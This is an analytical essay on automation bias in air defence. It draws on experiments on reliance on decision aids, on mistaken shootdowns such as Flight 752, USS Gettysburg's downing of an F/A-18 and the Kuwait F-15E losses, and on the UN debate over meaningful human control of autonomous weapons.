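Automation researchers often call relying on a machine too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse", terms from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997). Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and colleagues (2001) measured both in *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems*. They showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma, and asked whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students had an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability, with overall probabilities of 0.27 for misuse and 0.13 for disuse.

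If misuse means repeating the aid's mistakes and disuse means rejecting its correct answers, then *d* was 0.73 and *f* was 0.13, a ratio of 5.6. The thresholds for the three aids are 9, 3 and 1.5, so on these averages the students would have been more accurate than the two weaker aids and less accurate than the best one. Misuse was more frequent than disuse, but with a good aid disuse does more damage, because the aid gives many more correct answers than wrong ones.

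The experiment closest to combat is in Timothy Kogler's thesis, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Army Research Laboratory, 2003). Twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition from M16 rifles at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away that stayed up for three or four seconds. Each trial had ten enemy targets and five friendly ones, in different camouflage. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 per cent of the light. They fired with no aid, with a device that recognised every friendly target, or with one that recognised only three of the five. The device worked much like IFF, indicating either "friend" or "unknown". Before each trial, Kogler told the soldiers how reliable it was.

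Without the device, soldiers in the darkest goggles shot about 68 per cent of the friendly targets. With the perfect device they shot none in 180 opportunities. The imperfect device was better than no device in the dark, but soldiers shot friendly targets that it had labelled "unknown". In the clearest goggles, soldiers did not do significantly worse with the imperfect device than with the perfect one, because they relied more on their own eyes. They missed about one enemy target in ten in every condition, and took about 3.3 seconds to fire with the device and 3.4 without it.

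The soldiers knew that an "unknown" reply from the imperfect device was weak evidence, but they still fired on the basis of it when they had no other information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced a similar problem on a larger scale. Only twelve soldiers took part, but each shot under every condition, which makes comparisons between conditions more reliable than they would be with different soldiers in each.

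Australian researchers did not find automation bias among people who could see well enough to judge for themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets control a simulated remote gun in 2024. Each cadet watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who might be a threat. Some clips carried labels imitating those of an AI vision system, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether cadets decided correctly. What the person was carrying did make a difference in most conditions.

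The researchers suggest that the cadets trusted their own senses, and had perhaps discounted the labels because the briefing warned that they could be inaccurate. A null result in a study of this size does not rule out a modest effect. The contrast with Kogler's soldiers still makes sense, because people follow the aid when they cannot see the target and ignore it when they can. Patriot operators never see the aircraft, so they are always in the position where people follow the aid.

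### Friendly or hostile aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment closer to air defence, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then got a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

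Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the probability of changing was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident in the technology. But the advice might be correct, so these figures measure how much people relied on the AI more directly than whether they relied on it too much.

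The participants were also poor at the task. In practice they averaged 2.65 right answers out of 5, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Horowitz and Kahn defended using ordinary adults partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect trained personnel to identify aircraft differently.

In their next study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) found a reason. They ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians.

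| Easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not take the AI's correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Civilians still followed wrong advice more often than cadets after the researchers controlled for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. They estimated that, in trials where the AI was wrong, 8.3 per cent of the cadets' answers and 18.2 per cent of the civilians' would change to match it. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference to them.

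The bottom row seems to show that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, which the researchers interpret as algorithm aversion, an unwarranted preference for one's own judgement over a machine's. The figure is doubtful, because the paper describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, and there are too many of them. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, or 1,180 trials in all. About 44 per cent of the cadets' trials came with AI advice, so about 519 of the easier ones should have, and the table has 516. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those. The total therefore probably includes cadets who already agreed with the AI, kept their answer, and were counted as rejecting correct advice. The row above is less affected because it counts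 only people who changed their answer.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when AI was much more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The researchers acknowledge that they could not test errors of omission, and they only tentatively credit military education. Still, the cadets' results are some evidence against the idea that officers will inevitably accept whatever an algorithm tells them.

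### Advice on other subjects

Studies from 2026 on civilian tasks illustrate the formula's threshold. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people worked with AI systems to answer quiz questions. People alone got slightly more than a third right, and a randomly chosen AI got a little over half. Together they reached 81.7 per cent, better than always picking the best AI on the team for each question. A machine that is right about half the time has a threshold near 1, so people need only a modest ability to spot its mistakes. Only 7.7 per cent of final answers differed from both AI responses, and people contributed mostly by recognising good answers.

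People do less well when nothing on the screen is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had got right. On those it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. The advice helped mostly where the model needed no correction, which is discouraging if people are expected to supply *d*.

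A promising alternative is to collect the person's judgement before they see the machine's. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI decided separately, and a second person settled any disagreement. Across ten datasets, on which the AI was right 77 per cent of the time, this arrangement did better than giving people the AI's advice. When the AI was right, the final answer was right 10.4 percentage points more often than it was with advice. People who have already made up their minds seldom accept correct advice that contradicts them, while a second person with no position to defend tends to confirm it.

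A battery could in principle work this way, with one operator judging a track from its speed and altitude before seeing the software's label. But most of the gain in the study came from confirming the machine when it was right, which lowers *f*. The Patriot crews needed a higher *d*, which the study gives less reason to expect. The arrangement also requires a second person and time to decide, and a crew facing a ballistic missile may have neither.

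### From volunteers to combat crews

We can learn little about a real crew from the exact rates in these experiments. Volunteers risked nothing by being wrong, even in Kogler's experiment, where the targets did not shoot back. Fear could make an operator more or less careful, and the experiments do not show which. Most participants learned the task in minutes and worked alone, while the mistake on the Vincennes spread by voice through a crowded room.

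The machines were also much less accurate than a modern weapon is meant to be. They were right between about 50 and 90 per cent of the time, so the thresholds ran from 1 to 9, and people met enough errors to expect them. A Patriot operator may work for years without seeing a dangerous one. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. If so, *d* falls as *p* rises, while the threshold climbs from 9 towards 99. A person could still help if *f* fell faster than *d*, and someone who seldom questions a machine will seldom reverse its correct answers. Nobody has measured both rates for trained crews supervising a system that is right 99 per cent of the time.

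Differences between conditions probably carry over from the experiments better than the rates do. In several versions of the same task, people checked less when an aid was monitoring for them. They followed a doubtful aid more when they could see less. These patterns depend more on how the work is arranged than on who does it, and a Patriot crew at night with no data link was in about the worst arrangement the experiments cover.

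The experiments are much less informative about the Vincennes. In the laboratory, a wrong override usually means that someone rejected a correct recommendation, but Aegis made no recommendation. The closest parallel is the pilots who remembered cues that were never there, a result the researchers came across while studying something else.

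## Mistaken shootdowns since 2020 compared with the two patterns

Mistaken shootdowns since 2020 help to check whether wrong override and wrong acceptance describe the mistakes people make in combat. None of the following three incidents is a clear wrong override. In January 2020 an Iranian missile unit destroyed a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran. In December 2024 the crew of USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three more American fighters over Kuwait.

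| | What the system showed | What the crew believed | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 752, 2020 | A real aircraft, flying in the wrong direction | A threat was approaching from the south-west | Wrong acceptance, probably, of a false reading that came from a human mistake |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Friendly jets, marked "unknown" | Anti-ship cruise missiles were approaching | Neither; the crew trusted a missing identification and then supplied a wrong one |
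| Kuwait, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Impossible to classify yet |

### Flight 752 and the misaligned radar

Early on 8 January 2020, five days after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Iran raised the alert level of its air defences. From about 4 a.m., airliners needed military permission to leave. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 received permission at 6:10, according to World of Aviation's report on the July 2020 findings of Iran's civil aviation authority. About five minutes after take-off, two surface-to-air missiles destroyed the Boeing 737, killing all 176 people on board. Admiral Crowe had blamed Iran in 1988 for letting an airliner leave during a battle, and in 2020 the Iranian military let one leave while its own missile crews were on raised alert.

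The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired the missiles from a Tor-M1, a mobile short-range air defence system. The crew must realign its radar with north each time they move it. This unit had moved recently, and its alignment was wrong by 107 degrees. The Iranian authority blamed "human error in following the procedure", according to DW's *Iran* (2020).

The airliner was flying north-west, on a course of 309 degrees. The 107-degree error made it appear to the operator to be flying north-east, on a course of 56 degrees (309 + 107 − 360). Binnie (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, noticed that the authority's map gives the false course as 56 degrees but its text gives 52. Only 56 matches the stated error.

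A misalignment also shifts an aircraft's apparent position. The shift is twice the aircraft's distance multiplied by the sine of half the error, so with an error of 107 degrees, an airliner 10 km from the unit would have appeared about 16 km from its real position. Even an operator who knew that a flight had just left the airport would therefore have had trouble recognising it. But the misalignment would not have changed the aircraft's measured altitude or speed, so an operator who read the altitude more than once should have seen a steady climb, as the men on the Vincennes could have.

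Before firing, the operator was also supposed to contact a coordination centre, which would verify the target and approve the shot. Communication failed, and he fired the first missile without an answer. The Air Defense Coordination Center had cleared the airliner's departure, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020). If that was the centre he was trying to reach, someone there had the information needed to stop him.

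On this account the shootdown was a wrong acceptance, because the operator accepted a false direction that he had no obvious reason to doubt. It is an odd example because people had set up the radar wrongly, rather than the radar breaking down. One of the measurements was itself wrong, unlike in the Vincennes and Tornado cases.

The Tor operator therefore had a safeguard that the isolated Patriot crew in the Tornado case lacked, but it failed because he didn't wait. A rule requiring permission to fire works only if the operator holds fire when nobody replies, which is hard for someone who thinks he is under attack.

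Iran published its final report in March 2021, according to *Accident to the Boeing 737 registered UR-PSR operated by Air Ukraine International*, a notice from BEA, the French accident investigation agency. The Iranian investigators named the operator's actions as the primary cause. Canada, which had lost dozens of citizens, had its own team examine this explanation. The team judged it incomplete in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, finding that Iran had listed the errors without convincingly explaining how or why each one happened. It said Iran had not shown what the operator did, if anything, to find out whether the aircraft was civilian. Iran also had not identified the coordination centre's location, described its role, or made clear whether the Tor unit belonged to a larger battery.

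These gaps make the classification uncertain. Everything outsiders know about the operator's display comes from the state whose forces fired, and everyone above the operator benefits from an account in which the chain of errors ends with him. The misalignment is plausible, and the figures are roughly consistent. But if the operator saw the aircraft climbing and disregarded it, he ignored correct information while trusting false information, and would resemble the Vincennes crew as well as the Patriot crew.

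### The Gettysburg's "unknown" aircraft

USS Gettysburg is a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes. According to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, she was the first of the class to undergo deep modernisation, which made her the most advanced still in service. In December 2024 she was responsible for air defence of the ships around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The group was fighting the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that was attacking ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles.

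Early on 22 December, after the group's first strikes on Yemen, the Gettysburg's crew mistook two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired a Standard missile at each. The two airmen in the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed a plane-length or two behind the other jet and exploded in the sea. The crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. These details come from the Navy's 152-page investigation, which Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw, as reported in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

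Aegis showed the jets as "unknown", not as missiles, because the ship lacked the evidence that would have marked them as friendly. That evidence should have come from IFF, whose newer encrypted mode is called Mode 5, and from Link 16, a data link over which aircraft broadcast their position and identity.

Both had been failing for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators on the intermittent IFF faults. Operators sometimes saw out-of-date replies, sometimes no Mode 5 replies, and sometimes replies that did not match the ship's other tracking data. Link 16 went down for about three hours that evening.

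Other things went wrong in the last minutes. The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar on the E-2D Hawkeye, the surveillance plane overhead, had a fault. The sailors in the combat information centre were changing shifts, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

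The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF system was faulty. Investigators attributed the mistake partly to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Such a belief affects how much weight a crew gives a missing reply. An enemy missile never sends a friendly reply, so if a friendly aircraft fails to show one with probability *q*, a missing reply multiplies the odds that the contact is hostile by 1/*q*. For illustration, the table assumes that a crew's screens show ten friendly aircraft for every enemy missile.

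| Share of friendly aircraft that fail to show as friendly | Chance that a contact without a friendly reply is a missile |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 100% | 9% |

A crew who think their IFF works believe they are in the top row, where firing may look reasonable. If the equipment has failed completely, they are in the bottom row and can learn nothing from the missing reply. The Gettysburg's crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, which would have made an unidentified contact look even more dangerous.

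Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a fuller technical account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it before the Navy released its investigation and relied on unnamed sources, so his details are tentative. Eyer says the ships were under orders that night to kill anything they had not positively identified as friendly. He also says the missile system automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any shot and blocks the launch if it receives a friendly reply.

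If Eyer is right, the computer's last check depended on the same channel that had misled the crew, so one fault could defeat both.

### The crew's training and the unheard warnings

The Gettysburg had sailed with the carrier group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. The ship's crew took no part in planning the strikes of 21 December, and investigators found that members of the watch did not understand when or how the jets would return. The carrier's air wing had not sent its air defence briefing to every unit involved. When the Houthis hit back sooner than expected, commanders switched more aircraft to defending the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to express concern.

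A crew that knew the plan might have expected friendly jets in that part of the sky even with the IFF broken. The Gettysburg's crew did not understand the plan well, whereas the Vincennes crew had a timetable and misread it.

The investigators nevertheless concluded that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their finding that the sailors failed to give "forceful backup". This is the Navy's term for challenging a mistaken colleague or superior and persisting until the challenge gets through. The sailors had trained in it and were certified.

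Eyer describes three such failures. An operator on the Gettysburg received a valid friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landed, but when the crew detected the jet again afterwards, somebody marked it as an incoming missile. A second operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the ship's software. A woman on the carrier announced over the air defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not insist. Navy investigators reported that calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard, which supports Eyer's general account, but the details still depend on his sources.

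The warnings continued after the first launch. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols where staff had thought there was a missile. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who could have halted the engagement on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to hold fire.

The delay was a serious lapse, but it cannot have caused the first loss. The two launches were about a minute apart, so a prompt order could have protected at most the second crew. The investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot. Like Admiral Less in 1988, he had the authority to prevent a launch but very little time to discover that he needed to.

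### The lessons of 1988 aboard the Gettysburg

"Unknown" accurately described what the ship's equipment had established. The crew concluded for themselves that the target was a missile, much as a Vincennes sailor typed "F-14" onto a screen, because they trusted the equipment to recognise friendly forces. Their error was therefore neither a wrong override nor a simple wrong acceptance. Kogler's soldiers also shot friendly targets that their device had marked "unknown", but they knew how reliable the device was.

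According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), Navy investigators faulted the crew for, among other things, relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This fits poorly with the argument by Kahn and colleagues that the Navy is biased towards the human and the Army towards the system. One incident can't refute a claim about a whole service, but the Navy's habit of leaving identification to people did not make this crew sceptical of its equipment.

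After 1988, Fogarty and Crowe concentrated on making the aircraft's altitude easier to see and the voice circuits easier to use. The Gettysburg's crew instead needed a reliable warning that a source of identification had failed. Sailors had noticed the faults but had not properly reported them up the chain of command. If Eyer's account of the lost friendly reply is correct, the case also resembles the probable mix-up over track numbers in 1988. A crew member apparently identified the jet correctly, but the identification was lost after a break in radar coverage.

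The Navy did better at getting people to recognise the problem of silence than at fixing it. In 1988 nobody on the Vincennes pursued the call of "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft). By 2024 the Navy had a term for speaking up and a certificate for it, but the sailors who had doubts still did not make themselves heard.

Fogarty thought Rogers had acted reasonably on what his crew told him, but Hakimzadeh's team judged Hodges's decision against "the totality of information available" to him and found it neither reasonable nor prudent. Rogers might well have failed that test, because the correct altitude was available a few feet from his chair. The newer standard gives captains more reason to ask for a second reading, but it is harsh on a captain whose crew do not offer the information. Hodges left the ship after a standard two-year tour, according to The Washington Times (2025), and it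 is unclear from the redacted investigation whether the Navy removed him for cause.

In its short account, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blamed a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion, and did not mention the equipment. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failure contributed, though the same article lists the IFF and radar faults. At the press briefing, however, one Navy officer said that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

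Blaming only the crew would therefore be wrong, because sailors on other ships with the same fault could have faced the same false "unknown". Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, went further than Rogers's superiors had in 1988 by writing that he himself had failed to assess the risk building up in the strike group.

### The F-15s over Kuwait

Soon after 7 a.m. Kuwaiti time on 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six airmen ejected safely. The jets were taking part in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, which was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones at the time. In its brief statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said it was investigating the cause.

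Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* pointed out that Central Command had not specified whether the weapon came from the ground or the air. But many people took "air defenses" to mean missiles launched from the ground. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* recalled the Patriot losses of 2003, though it acknowledged that the cause of the Kuwait shootdown might not emerge soon.

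Within two days the Wall Street Journal published a different account, citing three people familiar with initial reports. They said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and brought down all three jets while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Sources who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine also suspected a Kuwaiti fighter, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. The two sets of sources may overlap, so the second report is only modest corroboration.

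The physical evidence fits the fighter account fairly well. In The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible* (2026), Tyler Rogoway noted that one F-15 fell with its tail fins missing and its engines burning, and that everyone survived. He thought this looked more like the work of small missiles hitting from behind than of the larger missiles that ground batteries usually fire. He added that the missiles may have been heat-seeking, which would have given the American crews no warning. These were inferences, and he could not confirm the newspaper's report.

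*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that the US Congressional Research Service counted the three F-15Es as friendly-fire losses. The count does not establish who fired or what weapon they used. As of early December 2026, Central Command does not appear to have published the findings of its investigation.

One Kuwaiti pilot therefore most likely shot down all three jets with air-to-air missiles, but officials have confirmed neither the pilot's involvement nor the type of missile. The public also doesn't know what the pilot's displays showed, whether he sent an IFF query, whether the F-15s' transponders were working, or whether a ground controller told him to fire. Without those facts, nobody can classify the shootdown as a wrong override or a wrong acceptance, and nothing published so far shows that automation caused it.

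If the press reports are right, the case may have little to do with supervisory control. It was daylight, and a fighter pilot close enough to see his target can identify it by eye, which Patriot and Aegis operators cannot do. If the pilot saw an F-15 and took it for an Iranian aircraft, he made an ordinary mistake of recognition. If he fired at a radar contact he couldn't see, because a controller called it hostile or it sent no IFF reply, his error was closer to that of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Three missiles fired at three aircraft suggest a settled belief that the whole group was hostile more than a single misreading, though a fault that affected all three jets could have produced that belief.

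Another loss occurred on 4 December 2026, when the pilot of an F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and American forces. Central Command's preliminary assessment attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The pilot is in good condition. It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16, and Central Command has not disclosed what the other crew saw on their displays.

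## What the two cases are used to argue about human control of weapons

In the debate about autonomous weapons, people who think a good machine should sometimes override its crew cite Flight 655, while people who think crews already have too little control cite the Patriot losses. Others care less about accuracy than about who is responsible for a death.

### Letting a reliable machine prevail

People were involved at every step of the Vincennes engagement, and 290 people died even though the ship's consoles had the airliner's correct altitude. The accuracy formula supports a more general argument that the more reliable a machine is, the harder it is for a person who can overrule it to avoid adding mistakes. A commander who insists on making the final decision may therefore cause more deaths than one who leaves it to a very reliable machine.

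Aegis produced no decision about the airliner that could have overridden the captain's. Any automatic shot would have depended on conditions the crew had loaded, so letting the machine decide would have meant replacing the judgement of the captain on the scene with that of whoever wrote the conditions. That might sometimes be wise, because people can write conditions calmly and test them.

A narrower version of the argument survives this reply. In this version, a machine could have the power to stop a shot but not to start one. Eyer says that the missile system on today's Aegis ships already blocks a launch if the target sends a friendly encrypted reply. A similar lock in 1988 might have held the missiles until a second officer confirmed the target whenever a track was climbing inside an air corridor and sending only a civil code, as Flight 655 was. An attacker could fly the same profile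 to gain a few seconds, though, and American captains had orders warning them of attackers who behaved normally until the last moment. The lock would also have helped little in 2003, when the software itself was wrong.

### Approval as a safeguard

Patriot crews had the authority to prevent both shootdowns and did not use it. Hawley remarked that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. On this view, a government that promises a "human in the loop" may be promising only that an operator will be present.

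Brookings quotes a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. The report's account of the F-18 loss fits this argument better than Hawley's does. It says that Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", which would make the loss a clear case of rubber-stamping. Adding an approval step would then be pointless. In Hawley's account, the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready and nobody approved a shot, which would show that a person can release a weapon without knowing it. In that case, an added approval step might have saved Lieutenant White.

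The best counterexample to the claim that human approval never works is Alpha Battery, whose officers had time to look at the flight data that night and held their fire. The West Point cadets who rarely switched to an AI's wrong answer also show that people do not accept everything a machine recommends. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that approval is a poor safeguard when the person has no time, no separate information and no reason to look. Hawley's remark seems to imply that better training would restore the safeguard, but by 2017 he doubted that any training could prepare people for this job.

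The Army did restore some human decisions. According to Brookings, by about 2020 the Army's manual allowed crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. Crews could still choose automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically did. This rule would not have protected the Tornado or the F-18, because it depends on the software classifying the target correctly, and the software had labelled both as missiles.

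### Bode and Watts on a falling standard

Bode and Watts argue that decades of air defence practice have made human control "meaningless" in two senses. It lacks significance because the systems are too fast and the tasks too complex for operators to deliberate. It has also come to mean less over time, as militaries handed one task after another to machines and left people with the rest.

At least 89 militaries use air defence systems, and diplomats have mostly treated them as unproblematic because they assume that strict limits keep people in control. Bode and Watts think this has created an unspoken norm about what human role is good enough. Nobody negotiated the norm, and it could undercut any treaty that demands more. Bode and Watts describe operators as "unintentionally, set up to fail". They acknowledge that accidents led to some tactical changes, but say that militaries did not reconsider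 whether to keep adding automation.

At the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, some states wanted to require that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate objected that in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, a person could not intervene meaningfully, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegate was using air defence to argue against a stricter rule for autonomous weapons in general, which is close to what Bode and Watts had predicted five years earlier.

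Their history can be challenged because practice has not moved in only one direction. The Patriot reforms that followed the shootdowns gave people more control than they had when the war began. Flight 655 also fits their history poorly, because the Vincennes crew made every important decision themselves. And a low standard of human control for stopping ballistic missiles need not spread to weapons that target vehicles or people, whose operators may have minutes or hours to decide. Singapore's statement shows that a state will try to apply the same standard to those weapons, but other states can refuse.

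### Keeping control for the sake of responsibility

One can also argue for human control while conceding that it reduces accuracy. At the same session, Panama's delegate said that human control was needed to determine who would be legally responsible if an autonomous weapon's operation led to a war crime. The *Statement on Box V* (2026) from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, likewise argues that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control. The law of war applies to people and states. A machine cannot explain itself to a court, but Rogers could be asked what he had in mind, and Fogarty drew sixteen considerations from the answers.

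These cases are not encouraging about whether human control leads to accountability. People were in charge during the three shootdowns, which killed 293 people, and the inquiries mostly found that they had behaved reasonably or followed their rules. The only sanctions that investigators are publicly known to have proposed are the letter of censure that Carlucci withdrew and the reprimand that an Army board recommended for the tactical director. A defender of human control can answer that people can be held responsible without being punished, and that even a public finding of reasonable conduct requires someone to account for what they did.

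Someone can also be held responsible without approving each shot. Israel's delegate in Geneva argued that people can exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits, the planning of a mission and the decision to switch it on. A commander who chooses automatic mode could then answer for what the system does. The Patriot losses show the weakness of this arrangement. Hawley traced the errors to many people's decisions over two decades, and when responsibility is spread that widely, it may be that nobody is held responsible, or only the most junior person at a console.

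The law does not clearly favour human control either. The Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. If a machine verifies targets better than a captain can, a captain who ignores it may be breaking that duty. The rule concerns civilians, so it bears much more on Flight 655 than on the Tornado and the F-18. The law of war does little to protect a force's own allies from mistakes. Anyone who wants human control even where it reduces accuracy also has to accept that more passengers and aircrew will be killed. That may be defensible if the loss of accuracy is small, but it would be hard to defend if a person more than doubled the number of wrong shots.

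### How the two standard phrases would judge the cases

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. The term has no agreed definition, but Bode and Watts make it testable by naming three conditions. Operators must understand how the system works, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's targeting decisions instead of over-trusting them. They should also be able to abort an attack.

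The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023 with the same wording. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise that judgment. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It exempts from its special senior review many supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, and this exemption covers much of what Patriot and Aegis do.

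In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government distinguished "control" from "judgment", arguing that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise little judgment if they only pressed a button reflexively to approve its recommendations. The table applies both phrases to the shootdowns, all of which happened before either phrase appeared in policy.

| | Meaningful human control, on Bode and Watts's conditions | Appropriate levels of human judgment |
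|---|---|---|
| Flight 655 | Largely met: the crew had authority, consoles with the correct data and several minutes | Met: the captain weighed many considerations and consulted his superior |
| Tornado | Not met: the crew had no training in this misclassification, no data link and perhaps a minute | Unclear: the crew decided to fire under approved rules, but on a label they could hardly check |
| F-18 | Not met: the tactical director misunderstood the mode, or an operator approved without checking | Not met on Hawley's account or the 2019 one; arguably met if, as Central Command wrote, staff meant to launch |

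Neither phrase rules out both errors. "Meaningful human control" covers the Patriot losses well, because its conditions describe what those crews lacked, but it hardly covers the Vincennes, whose crew had most of what the conditions require and made the mistake anyway. If the phrase also required crews to actually use the data, "the crew lacked meaningful control" would mean little more than "the crew made a mistake", and an inspector could not tell before a war whether a ship met the standard.

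The standard of "appropriate" judgement is looser still. It rules out a shot that nobody intended, but it doesn't require judgement to rest on correct information, so it allows the Vincennes decision, which killed the most people. The directive's detailed requirements are better than its general wording. They include realistic testing and interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and that show the system's status. A tactical director who could see that his batteries were in automatic mode might not have given the order that released the missile.

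### The UN talks after November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 their group of experts adopted a report containing elements for a possible agreement. It characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

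Patriot in automatic mode matches this closely, and an Aegis ship with firing conditions loaded probably does too. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that the wording depends on what a system can do. Read literally, it would cover a Patriot battery even while the crew were authorising every shot. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, but the final text requires only that the components operate together. Sari thinks that sensors and computers elsewhere on a network might now count as parts of the weapon. Something like this existed in 1988, when the track number the Vincennes used for the airliner came from the Sides over a data link.

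Experts disagreed over whether the text should say "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment". Israel preferred the second because the first could suggest continuous human control while the weapon operates. Greece and Canada preferred the first but were willing to accept the second, which appears in the final report. According to United Nations transcripts, Turkey said this wording sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. On that reading, the people who wrote Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles had exercised some of the required judgment over the Tornado years before its flight.

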